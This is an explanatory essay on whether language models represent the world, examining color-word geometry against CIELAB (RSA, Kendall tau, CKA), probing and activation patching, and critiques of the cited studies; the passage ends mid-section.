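# Color Geometry and Belief Attribution in Language Models as Evidence of World Understanding

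## The claim that language models represent the world

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a passage of text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the network processes an enormous amount of human writing and assigns a probability to every possible continuation at each point. The training software then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the writer's actual continuation slightly more probable. ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors all begin this way. People have long argued about whether pretraining teaches a network anything about the world, or only about text.

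*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), a survey of other researchers' results, is a well-known statement of the first view. Bowman, who worked at New York University and at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote that models often appear to "learn and use representations of the outside world". The first two findings listed as evidence were that models' internal states for color words closely mirror the facts of human color perception, and that models can infer what a document's author knows or believes and use this to predict how the document will continue. Jacob Andreas had set out the second idea the year before.

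Bowman qualified the claim by adding that the models of the time did this "only weakly and sporadically". The evidence was clearest in the largest and most recent models, so Bowman expected the effect to become more robust with scale. The claim is also that models both learn and use representations of the world, and an experiment can show that a model has learned a representation without showing that the model uses it.

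Neither finding is what one would expect from the training procedure. A model trained only on text receives no images. It receives the word "blue" as a number, the word's position in a fixed vocabulary list, and that number carries no information about the color. The model also has no access to authors beyond the text they wrote. These limits explain the common intuition that language models are statistical next-word predictors and so cannot learn or reason about anything but text.

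Bowman accepted the premise for some models but rejected the inference. A phrase such as "The cup is blue, almost the color of" illustrates why the inference is weak. People who write that have seen cups, and they continue with the sea or a pair of jeans far more often than a tomato. A network that predicts such continuations well has learned, from what people write, something about which things look alike.

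Specialists disagreed about how far that could go. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed people who work on language technology. It found that 51% agreed that language models can understand language, and 67% agreed if the model also had images or other data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding. Some respondents apparently believed that a model can learn to understand language from text, but that text-only tests can't measure that understanding. This is one reason to examine the inside of the models as well as their answers. Bowman set aside the dispute over the word "understanding".

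### How a sentence becomes numbers

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "The cup is blue." can be split into five tokens, one for each word and one for the period. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state.

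Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the layer's work as a sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for each token up to that point, with the weights adding up to one, and adds a weighted blend of information from those tokens to the current hidden state. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, information from early layers can persist into later layers that don't use it.

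Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The cup is blue", the hidden state at "cup" cannot record the color, because "blue" comes later. The state at "blue" can carry the color and, if an attention head attends to "cup", that the color belongs to a cup. To predict "blue" after "The cup is blue. The color of the cup is", the model has to bring the color from the first sentence to the final "is", because the last layer's hidden state at that token determines the probabilities for the next one.

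### Reading the color with a probe

A linear probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property off a language model's hidden states, without changing the language model itself. For the cup, they would write a few hundred short texts, some with a blue cup and some with a red one, run the language model on each, and save the hidden state *h* at a chosen token and layer. They would then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w · h + b* is positive for blue and negative for red. If the probe sorts new texts correctly, the hidden states contain the color in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

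A probe that reads color from the hidden state at the word "blue" is almost certain to succeed, because that state usually encodes the word itself. A harder test is to read an object's state after a whole passage about it. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes such a test with texts about beakers. Each text begins by stating the amount and color of each beaker's contents, and a linear probe predicts what each beaker holds at the end. Bowman cited this line of work as evidence that models represent the objects in a story and update those representations as the story goes on.

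Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, have since qualified that view. They gave models a description of seven boxes, then instructions to put in, remove or move objects, then a question about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, an open model, probes at the final token identified whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance is about 12%. The model gathered the relevant facts once the question specified a box, rather than updating a full inventory throughout the text. A researcher who probed only for the full inventory would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost track of the objects.

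High accuracy can also come from the probe instead of the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train the same probe again on randomly assigned labels. A probe that scores 95% on the true labels and 90% on the random ones has mostly memorized its examples. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is a better measure than accuracy alone. Linear probes tend to show a larger gap than more complex ones, which is a good part of their appeal.

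### Swapping blue for red

A probe leaves the language model's behavior alone. Activation patching interferes with it: researchers replace part of a model's internal state with the same part from another input, to see whether the output changes. Following the procedure of Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the cup experiment would go like this:

1. Run the model on "The cup is red. The color of the cup is" and save its hidden states.
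2. Run it on "The cup is blue. The color of the cup is", but at one chosen token and layer overwrite the hidden state with the one from the red run.
3. Compare the probabilities of "red" and "blue" as the next token with those from an undisturbed run.
4. Repeat at other tokens and layers, to map where the color matters.

If probability moves from "blue" to "red", the model uses information in that hidden state to answer. The two texts differ by only one word, so that information concerns the color, not cups or grammar.

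Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, ran a real experiment like this one. They introduce the problem with a green square and a blue circle, where a model must track which color belongs to which shape, but their main tests use people and places. A text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The researchers replaced the model's internal states at one country's token with states from a text that named another country. The model's answer about the person paired with the original country changed to match the new one, while its answer about the other person stayed the same.

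A whole hidden state holds much besides color, so a successful swap does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a more precise test that swaps only the part of the hidden state along the probe's direction, given by the weights *w*. If the answer still changes to "red", the model and the probe are using the same information.

Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a swap can show either that a state is sufficient for an answer or that it is necessary. If the incoming state makes the model answer "red", that state was sufficient for the answer, whereas if the swap only stops the model from answering "blue", the original state was necessary for "blue". When a model stores the color twice, either copy may be sufficient for the answer, and neither is necessary.

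### Present but not used

Suppose a probe reads the cup's color almost perfectly from the hidden state at the period after the first sentence, but swapping that state leaves the answer at "blue". An attention head at the final "is" may be getting the color directly from the word "blue", in which case the copy at the period doesn't affect the answer. The probe's accuracy shows that the color is present at the period, but it is no evidence that the model uses the color from there. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing and notes that early work largely assumed that models use the information probes find.

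In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny models, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the last opening bracket that still lacks a partner. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could estimate the depth of nesting from the hidden states, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Yet removing the direction that encodes depth did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with just over one point for blocking a random link. Further interventions indicated that the models do use the hidden states' record of the nesting to help determine where the attention goes.

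*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found the same gap in a larger open model, Qwen3 14B. The relation between a concept and its parent category was often readable in the model, but the directions encoding it had only a weak effect on which words the model predicted. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both counts, so not every model shows the gap.

A swap that doesn't change the answer is also weak evidence, because some models have backup components that take over when researchers disrupt the usual ones. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. If the answer stays "blue" after a swap, the color may still have reached it by another route.

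Researchers now use this distinction to define a "world model". In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a long walk through a grid whose positions were labeled with arbitrary words. The models' hidden states for these words came to mirror the layout of the grid. But when the models had to infer a simple rule, such as "two steps down", from a few examples and apply it, their accuracy was only about 40%, even on a four-by-four grid. Some models passed 75% when the text spelled out the coordinates, so the rule itself was not the obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it is readable but plays no causal role in the response, and deployable if it does.

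Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, then raised the scores by putting solved examples from other grids before the problem. Probes recovered the layout no better than before, but erasing it from the hidden states now harmed the answers more, so the models were relying on it more. Matsutani and colleagues credit a model with a world model only if a property of the world can be recovered from its internal states and those states causally contribute to its predictions. If a model's hidden states for color words line up with human perception, that supports only the first condition.

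### Knowledge of the world or knowledge of writing

Patching shows which hidden states a model uses to produce its answer, but not whether the model understands the world. Swapping the hidden states changes the answer from "blue" to "red". This would happen in a model with some grasp of colored things, but also in one that has learned only how people write, including the habit of answering "red" after a sentence about a red cup, because both models would use their hidden states to answer.

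The two findings that Bowman listed may show a rudimentary understanding of the world, or only well-organized knowledge of how people write. Writing carries traces of what writers see, so a model could learn a humanlike arrangement of color words without connecting the words to colors. Stories about mistaken people follow familiar patterns, and a model could continue them correctly by following those patterns. Which explanation is correct depends largely on how a model performs when a situation departs from the patterns in its training text.

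Experiments on text-only models also can't fully show what today's models understand, since some now learn from more than text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, code, images, audio and video among the training data. The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Bowman pointed out in 2023 that image processing and interactive training make it literally false to say that such systems learn only by predicting text.

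Some recent models share internal states between pictures and words. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, took the hidden state at "animal" in the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" and fed it to the same model's image generator. The generator produced a picture of an elephant, though neither the question nor the model's answer had mentioned one. If such a model places blue nearer to violet than to yellow, it may have learned that from photographs. A text-only model can have learned it only from text, so it is a cleaner test of how much writing alone conveys.

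## Comparing color words in a model with human color perception

The color finding on Bowman's list goes back to a study of three older language models, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021). The study tested whether color words that lie close together inside a model name colors that look alike to people. Grounding is whatever connects a word to the thing it refers to, and these models had learned only from text.

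The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, and ELECTRA learned to spot replaced words. None of them is a chatbot or was trained to predict the next token. They also read a sentence in both directions, so in "The cup is blue" the hidden state at "cup" can carry information about the color.

### Chips, coordinates and names

The colors in the study come from the Munsell system, a standard catalog of colors. Researchers who study color naming usually work with 330 Munsell chips, each a small sample of one color. *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* describes the set as 320 chips covering 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten chips running from black through gray to white. Each colored chip is as saturated as the system allows for its hue and lightness.

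The color space CIELAB gives every chip three coordinates. *L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, *a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and *b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Its designers wanted the distance between two colors to approximate the difference that people see. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) puts the smallest difference people can notice at about 2.3 units. The paper compares newer models with CIELAB using a related score called centered kernel alignment (CKA).

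CIELAB distance approximates human color judgments well but unevenly. In *A Quantitative Theory of Human Color Choices*, Komarova and Jameson (2013) showed 52 people sets of three colors and had them pick the odd one out. CIELAB distance explained their choices at a level of 81% across all colors and 79% among reds, but only 66% among blues. Even a model that matched human judgments perfectly would therefore differ somewhat from CIELAB.

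To connect words to chips, Abdou and colleagues used data from Lindsey and Brown's *The color lexicon of American English* (2014). Fifty-one speakers of American English named all 330 chips in their own words, using 122 different one-word terms. Abdou and colleagues dropped every term that appeared fewer than 100 times, such as "seafoam" and "puke". That left 18 terms: the eleven basic color terms of English (black, white, gray, red, green, blue, yellow, brown, orange, pink and purple) plus maroon, peach, olive, turquoise, violet, lavender and aqua.

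The researchers then assigned each of the 18 terms a single point in CIELAB, called its centroid. For "red", they averaged the coordinates of the chips that speakers had called red. A centroid need not coincide with any actual chip.

### One list of numbers per word

A model's hidden state for "red" changes with the sentence around it, so the word has no single position inside the model. Abdou and colleagues tried three inputs for getting one vector, or list of numbers, for each word: the word alone, sentences containing it from Common Crawl (a huge collection of web pages), and sentences they built from templates. For both kinds of sentences, they averaged the word's hidden states over all its sentences, separately at each layer.

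The templates produced sentences like "the fan is red", "I have a red fan" and "the red fan is there". The researchers filled them with 122 objects that come in many colors, so every color word appeared in the same 366 sentences. In ordinary text, "yellow" appears near "bananas" and "green" near "grass", and those nearby words could affect the hidden states. Because the sentences here were identical except for the color word, differences between the vectors can come only from what the model has learned about the color words.

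### Comparing two tables of similarities

The two sets of positions have no coordinates in common. A BERT vector in this study has 1,024 numbers, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to stand for lightness or redness. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing the pattern of similarities within each set instead of the coordinates. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes how researchers apply it to the brain. They measure the activity that each stimulus produces, tabulate how much each pair of activity patterns differs, and correlate that table with one from another brain region or a computer model. They don't have to match individual neurons to units in the computer model.

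For the color words, the procedure goes like this:

1. Compute the correlation between the vectors of every pair of words. This gives the model's similarity table.
2. Convert the CIELAB distance between every pair of centroids into a similarity. This gives the color table.
3. Measure how far the two tables agree on which pairs are more alike.

The formula in the second step is

similarity = exp(−*c* × distance²), with *c* = 0.001

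Two identical colors have a similarity of 1. At a distance of 10 the similarity is about 0.90, at 30 it is 0.41, and at 100 it is practically zero. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (Jraissati and Douven, 2017) describes an earlier use of the same formula, in a theory of why languages divide up the colors as they do. The formula is based on the idea that beyond a certain distance two colors simply look different, and moving them further apart doesn't make them look any less similar.

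The third step uses Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two lists rank the same items. Here the items are pairs of colors. Take any two pairs, say red–orange and red–blue. If both tables rate the same pair as more alike, the comparison counts as an agreement, and otherwise as a disagreement. Then

tau = (agreements − disagreements) / number of comparisons

Tau is 1 if the tables rank all the pairs identically, −1 if the rankings are exactly opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of comparisons on which the tables agree is (1 + tau)/2.

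The constant *c* hardly matters because tau depends only on the ranking of the pairs. The formula gives larger distances smaller similarities whatever the value of *c*, so the ranking stays the same.

### Four colors by hand

Suppose there are only four color terms, with these invented centroids (*L*, *a*, *b*): red (40, 50, 30), orange (60, 40, 60), pink (70, 30, 0) and blue (50, −10, −30). From red to orange, the coordinates change by 20, −10 and 30. The squared distance is 400 + 100 + 900 = 1,400, so the similarity is exp(−1.4), or about 0.25. (The real study used a refined version of this distance.) The table gives the same calculation for all six pairs, next to similarities from an imaginary language model.

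| Pair | CIELAB distance | CIELAB similarity | Model similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 37 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| red–pink | 47 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| pink–blue | 54 | 0.055 | 0.70 |
| orange–pink | 62 | 0.022 | 0.75 |
| red–blue | 85 | 0.0007 | 0.90 |
| orange–blue | 103 | 0.00002 | 0.65 |

Six pairs give 15 comparisons. The model rates red–blue as the most similar pair, so it disagrees with CIELAB on how red–blue compares with each of the four pairs above it in the table. It also reverses the order of red–orange and red–pink, and of pink–blue and orange–pink. With six disagreements and nine agreements, tau is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20, and the two tables agree on 60% of the comparisons.

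One misplaced pair, red–blue, accounts for most of the disagreement between the tables. Without it, the tables would agree on eight of the remaining ten comparisons, and tau would be 0.60. The error is natural for a model that learns from text, because "red" and "blue" are both common words that people use in much the same sentences, for cars, shirts and political parties.

The 18 terms in the real study make 153 pairs and 11,628 comparisons between pairs. BERT's best result with sentences was a tau of 0.26, which means it ordered about 63% of the comparisons as CIELAB does, where guessing would get 50%. The match isn't just chance, because the correlations were no longer significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the color centroids at random. But it is loose, so Bowman's phrase that the internal states "closely mirror" human color perception is too strong.

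The agreement was also coarse. In both CIELAB and BERT, the nearest neighbors of violet included purple, lavender, pink and orange, and the furthest terms included aqua, olive, black and gray. Within such groups, BERT's ordering did not consistently match CIELAB's.

### BERT against simpler methods

Abdou and colleagues ran the same comparison with two much simpler ways of turning words into vectors, to check whether the tau of 0.26 reflected something sophisticated that BERT had learned or a pattern plain enough in the text for any method to find.

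One was to count which words appear next to each color word. The counts go into a score called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(red, wine) = log [ P(red and wine together) / (P(red) × P(wine)) ]

The score is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often. The vector for "red" is the list of its scores with every word in the vocabulary. The researchers computed the scores without a neural network, by counting neighbors within one, two or three words of the color term.

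The other was fastText, an older program that learns one vector for each word from the words around it. Unlike BERT, it has no stack of layers and doesn't adjust a word's vector to fit the sentence.

| Method | Best tau | Average tau over layers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, web sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| BERT, templates | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| ELECTRA, web sentences | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| ELECTRA, templates | 0.23 | 0.16 |
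| RoBERTa, web sentences | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| RoBERTa, templates | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| fastText | 0.23 | (no layers) |
| Co-occurrence counts, up to three words away | 0.17 | (no layers) |

Abdou and colleagues concluded that simple models can learn part of the signal, but that large-scale pretraining such as BERT's captures it "markedly better". That is a fair description of BERT's lead over the counts, since BERT agrees with CIELAB on about 63% of comparisons and the best counts on about 58%. But BERT's lead over fastText is too small to fit that description. It is at most 0.03, or three more agreements in every 200 comparisons, and RoBERTa with sentences does worse than fastText.

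The comparison also favors BERT, because its 0.26 comes from the best of its many layers, while fastText has only one vector per word. BERT's average over layers is below fastText's score. The paper's significance tests compare each correlation with zero rather than comparing BERT's with fastText's, and with only 18 words, a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

The highest tau in the study was 0.33, from RoBERTa when given only the color word. It is hard to conclude much from this score, because RoBERTa's average over layers in that condition was only 0.02. BERT's and ELECTRA's averages were about as low. The researchers point out that the models were probably never trained on color words standing alone, so their hidden states for them may be erratic.

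The baselines support the paper's more basic claim, that ordinary writing contains information about which colors look alike. They also show that a program can extract much of this information without anything resembling understanding. For example, lists of the words that tend to occur within three words of each color word, such as "red", already match human color perception better than chance.

### Predicting the color of a chip

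RSA gives every one of a vector's numbers a say in the result. If BERT stores color in a small part of the vector and uses the rest for grammar, word frequency and everything else, the rest can drown out the color. Abdou and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which a linear probe could pick out whichever numbers were useful. The probe predicts the three CIELAB coordinates of a chip:

1. For each chip, average the vectors of the words that the 51 speakers used for it, giving more weight to words that more speakers used.
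2. On five-sixths of the chips, fit a linear map from these averages to *L*, *a* and *b*, with a penalty that discourages large weights.
3. Predict the colors of the remaining sixth, and repeat with a different sixth until every chip has had its turn.
4. Record how much of the variation in color the predictions explain.
5. Reassign the chips' CIELAB coordinates at random, fit the probe again, and subtract the new score from the old one. Repeat this ten times and average.

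The last step is Hewitt and Liang's check for memorization, where selectivity is again the difference between the real and control scores. With sentences, the three language models had a best selectivity of 0.74 to 0.78, and the templates gave the higher scores. Although these scores suggest a much closer match than a tau of 0.26, fastText scored 0.72 and the co-occurrence counts scored 0.70 to 0.72, so "markedly better" describes these results even less well than the RSA results.

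A probe can accurately predict colors from a model's vectors even when the overall arrangement of those vectors looks little like human color space. Kriegeskorte and Kievit cite a similar example from the brain. Brouwer and Heeger found that activity in V1, an early visual area, reveals which color a person is looking at, but the arrangement of the activity patterns reflected perceptual color space only in V4, a later area.

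### How much of the score comes from the speakers

The linear test has a more basic problem, though nobody appears to have published this objection. A chip has no word vector of its own, so the researchers build one for the probe from the answers people gave when they looked at the chip. Those answers carry information about the chip's color before any language model is involved.

Take three chips. All 51 speakers call chip A "red", and all of them call chip C "orange". Chip B lies halfway between, and the speakers split evenly (ignore the odd one out). Now throw away the language model and give each word an arbitrary vector of two numbers, say (3, 1) for "red" and (1, 1) for "orange". The inputs are then:

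- chip A: (3, 1)
- chip B: (2, 1), the average of the two words
- chip C: (1, 1)

Let chip A have a lightness of 40 and chip C a lightness of 60. A linear map that fits both is

lightness = 70 × second number − 10 × first number

For chip B, which was not used to fit the map, this gives 70 − 20 = 50, which is exactly right for a color halfway between the other two. The same method works for *a* and *b*. The vectors contain no knowledge of color, and the prediction succeeds because half the speakers said "red" and half said "orange".

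The control doesn't detect this. Suppose the shuffle gives chip A a lightness of 50, chip B 60 and chip C 40. The map that fits A and C now predicts 45 for B instead of 60. The arbitrary vectors do well on the true colors and badly on the shuffled ones, so their selectivity is high. Shuffling the colors breaks the link between the chips and the speakers' answers, and any link between the chips and the model. The control rules out memorization, but it doesn't show whether the useful information came from the model or from the speakers.

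The argument extends to all 18 words. Averaging the word vectors and then applying a linear map gives the same result as applying the map to each vector and then averaging. Fitting the probe therefore amounts to choosing one CIELAB point for each word and predicting each chip's color as an average of those points, weighted by how often speakers used each word for that chip. If the 18 vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send them to any 18 points. Eighteen arbitrary vectors of a thousand numbers each are almost certain to be linearly independent.

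The word vectors can still make some difference, because the penalty on large weights makes some choices of points easier to reach than others. This may account for the difference of a few hundredths between the scores for BERT and the counts, and that difference may reflect something BERT has learned about color, but most of the score can be explained without assuming that BERT has learned anything about color.

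Real naming data have the pattern the example relies on. Lindsey and Brown found that most of the less common terms named colors at the boundaries between basic categories, where speakers disagreed about the name. So a mixture of names for a chip is a good clue that it lies between two familiar colors.

The probe's errors also fit this explanation. It did worse on groups of chips that most speakers called "green" or "blue". In English, each word covers a wide range of colors. If everyone calls both a pale and a dark chip "green", the two chips have identical inputs and no probe can tell them apart.

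Every input to the probe is a blend of the same 18 word vectors, so the inputs can vary in at most 18 independent ways, whatever the model has learned. This makes a further result look less informative. Abdou and colleagues found that a probe with most of its weight on about ten of a vector's numbers could explain about 40% of the variation in color, and one with most of its weight on 30 to 40 could explain 70%. They took this as a sign that a small part of the vector carries the color information.

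A better control would keep the speakers' answers and replace the word vectors with random ones. If random vectors scored around 0.70, the linear test would provide almost no evidence about language models. Another option is to use one person's description at a time instead of averaging over speakers. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) examined free-form descriptions of colors and found that the match with perception drops considerably when the descriptions are subjective or abstract. This result doesn't establish whether pooling names inflated the original score, because such descriptions are also harder to interpret than "red" or "blue".

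RSA does not have this weakness. It also uses the speakers' answers, but only to decide which color each word stands for. The model's similarity table comes from the word vectors alone, and random vectors would give a tau of around zero. The tau of 0.26 is therefore better evidence about BERT than the higher score of 0.76.

### Which models and words matched best

Abdou and colleagues also compared four smaller versions of BERT, with 4 to 12 layers, and found that the larger ones aligned better with CIELAB. This fits Bowman's expectation that such representations become more robust with scale, though all of these models are tiny by today's standards.

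Warm colors, such as reds, oranges and yellows, matched better on average than cool ones. The researchers connected this with work on how efficiently people communicate about color, in which one person names a color chip and another guesses which chip it was. Warm colors are easier to communicate in this task. If people use warm color words more precisely, text may contain more precise information about those colors.

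Part of the gap may instead come from CIELAB, which predicts people's judgments of color similarity less well for blues than for reds. A model that had learned those judgments from text would therefore appear to do worse on blues. The shape of the space may also contribute. Jraissati and Douven note that the most saturated red and yellow chips bulge outward in CIELAB, while the blues and greens are less saturated and form dents. This leaves cool colors less room to differ from one another, so small errors in a model's table could more easily change their order.

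After accounting for how common each word is, the researchers also found a weaker match for words that often occur in fixed phrases. The phrase "Red Army", for example, has little to do with how anything looks, and it connects "red" to soldiers and Soviet history instead of to other colors. Words that appear in a wider variety of grammatical roles matched better, and so did words that often come directly before a noun as adjectives, as in "a red fan".

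Sentences like "the banana is yellow" gave no measurable advantage. This is surprising, because they state an object's color outright and seem the most obvious place to learn about color from text. Perhaps people seldom write down what everyone can see, so such sentences are too rare or unusual to matter. The analysis can't settle this with only 18 color words, and it can't establish whether the usage patterns that correlate with a better match cause it.

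## How well the color match holds in newer models

In October 2026, Loyola and colleagues compared CIELAB with six models that, unlike those in the 2021 study, generate text one token at a time: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and PaliGemma2-3B. The number before "B" is the approximate size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first five models learned from text alone, while PaliGemma2 also learned from images. All six date from 2023 or 2024, newer than BERT but far behind the best models of late 2026.

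The researchers used whole descriptions of colors instead of single words. Their main dataset has 8,521 descriptions in ten languages, more than half of them in English. Each comes with the CIELAB coordinates of the color a person was describing. The descriptions range from plain ones, such as "dark green", to less plain ones, such as "shark skin". A second dataset has 21,364 names in six languages from a website where people make up names for colors, such as "garden's darkest night". A third has 122 Munsell chips.

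At each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of each description's tokens into one vector. They included layer 0, where the model has looked up a fixed list of numbers for each token but has not yet combined information across tokens.

### Centered kernel alignment

Loyola and colleagues compared the vectors with CIELAB using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Like RSA, it compares two tables of similarities, but it uses the sizes of the similarities and not only their ranking. The calculation has three steps:

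1. Turn the distances between items into similarities with exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ is the median distance. This gives a model table *K* and a color table *L*.
2. Center each table: from every entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table.
3. Multiply matching entries of the centered tables *K′* and *L′*, add up the products, and scale the result:

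CKA = Σ *K′ᵢⱼ* *L′ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *K′ᵢⱼ*² × Σ *L′ᵢⱼ*²)

The score is 1 if the centered tables agree perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating the vectors or scaling them all by the same factor does not change the score.

Take three colors and an imaginary model that puts red next to blue instead of orange:

| Entry | Color table | Centered | Model table | Centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
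| red with itself | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| orange with itself | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.67 |
| blue with itself | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.27 |
| red–orange | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.2 | −0.33 |
| red–blue | 0.2 | −0.33 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| orange–blue | 0.2 | −0.33 | 0.2 | −0.33 |

The last three entries occur twice in each full table, once in each direction. The products add up to 0.56 and the squares in each table add up to 1.04, so CKA is 0.56/1.04, or 0.54.

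The score is high for a model that pairs red with blue because every color is perfectly similar to itself in both tables. With only three colors, these self-comparisons make up a third of the entries. Their share shrinks as the number of colors grows, so small samples tend to score higher than large ones.

### Alignment is weak and fades with depth

Loyola and colleagues were concerned about sample size, because the Munsell chips scored higher than the much larger sets of descriptions. They therefore drew five random samples of 122 English descriptions from the main dataset, to match the number of chips. The averages over the five samples were:

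| Model | Highest CKA | Layer of the highest score | CKA at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 4.4 (varied between samples) | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |

With samples of up to 1,000 descriptions, the highest scores changed little, at 0.19 to 0.22, but the last-layer scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.10. This suggests that the match in early layers is fairly robust, while much of the apparent match at the last layer comes from using small samples. These scores can't be compared with BERT's tau of 0.26, which is on a different scale.

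Bowman expected representations of the world to become more robust as models grow. The two Gemma models are the only pair here from the same family. The larger model's color match peaked no higher than the smaller's, though the larger model kept more of the match at the end.

A model can score low at the last layer and still contain information about the color. The last layer is used to predict the next token, and "dark green" and "dark blue" can both precede "shirt" or "paint". Loyola and colleagues suggest that late layers reorganize the vectors for this prediction, which makes them reflect color similarity less closely. They also found that alignment was higher in layers where the vectors spread over more independent directions. But alignment and spread both tend to fall toward the output, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

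### Shared words can produce the match

English descriptions that contained a basic color term like "red" or "green", such as "bright red", reached a CKA of 0.31 to 0.41. Descriptions without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10.

Loyola and colleagues conclude that perceptual structure appears mainly when language names a standard color category. A simpler explanation is that descriptions of similar colors often share a word. For example, we can assign "dark", "light", "bright", "green" and "red" arbitrary vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, and represent each description by the average of its word vectors. "Dark green" and "light green" then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share a word, while "dark green" and "bright red" have a similarity of 0. The two greens are closer even though the vectors contain no information about color.

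The position of the peak supports this explanation. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the match was best at layer 0 in all five samples. At that layer, the vector for "dark green" is just the average of two entries in a lookup table, as in the example. The paper's abstract places the peak in intermediate layers, which does not fit these three models.

But the lookup table is also learned in training and could place "teal" near "green", so a peak at layer 0 doesn't show that the models learned nothing about color. A good test would assign each word a random vector, so that descriptions sharing a word still share its vector, and measure how much of the score remains. Loyola and colleagues report that random representations score near zero, but if they used a separate random vector for each description, that would also remove the effect of shared words. The 2021 RSA result avoids this problem because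 it comes from comparing single color words.

### A common geometry across languages

Loyola and colleagues also used CKA to compare languages with each other. For each pair of languages, they took the colors that people had described in both, built a similarity table from each language's descriptions, and measured how well the two tables agreed. At layer 0, the average agreement was 0.60 to 0.71 in the text-only models and 0.56 in PaliGemma2. At the last layer, it was 0.29 to 0.56. Agreement did not always fall steadily. In Gemma-2-9B, it dropped from 0.62 to 0.13 halfway through the layers, then recovered to 0.47.

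The languages matched each other much more closely than any of them matched CIELAB, so the researchers concluded that the models learn a shared geometry of color language rather than color perception. On this view, the shared part comes from regularities in how people name colors and use those names.

Shared words could explain this result too. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, as do the Spanish *verde oscuro* and *verde claro*. If English and Spanish speakers divide colors in similar ways, the two tables will agree even if the model hasn't learned that *verde* means "green". The common geometry may then come more from the descriptions than from anything the models have learned.

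The comparison with CIELAB is also harder to score well on. Two people can write "green" for visibly different colors, and a reader couldn't tell the colors apart from the descriptions. Even a perfect model would therefore score below 1, and without knowing how far below, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the models. The results are good evidence that the arrangement of these vectors follows color vocabulary more closely than it follows CIELAB, but weaker evidence about how much the models know about how colors look.

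The paper's tables give PaliGemma2's agreement between languages but no CIELAB score. That score could have helped here, because PaliGemma2 is the only one of the six models that learned from images.

### Does better alignment help with color tasks?

If the geometry matters for color tasks, those tasks should be easier at layers that match CIELAB better. Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes on several of these tasks, including telling warm colors from cool ones. Against a chance level of 50%, the probes reached 96.7% accuracy on Mistral at layer 6, 95.0% on Llama at layer 4 and 90.8% on Qwen at layer 2.

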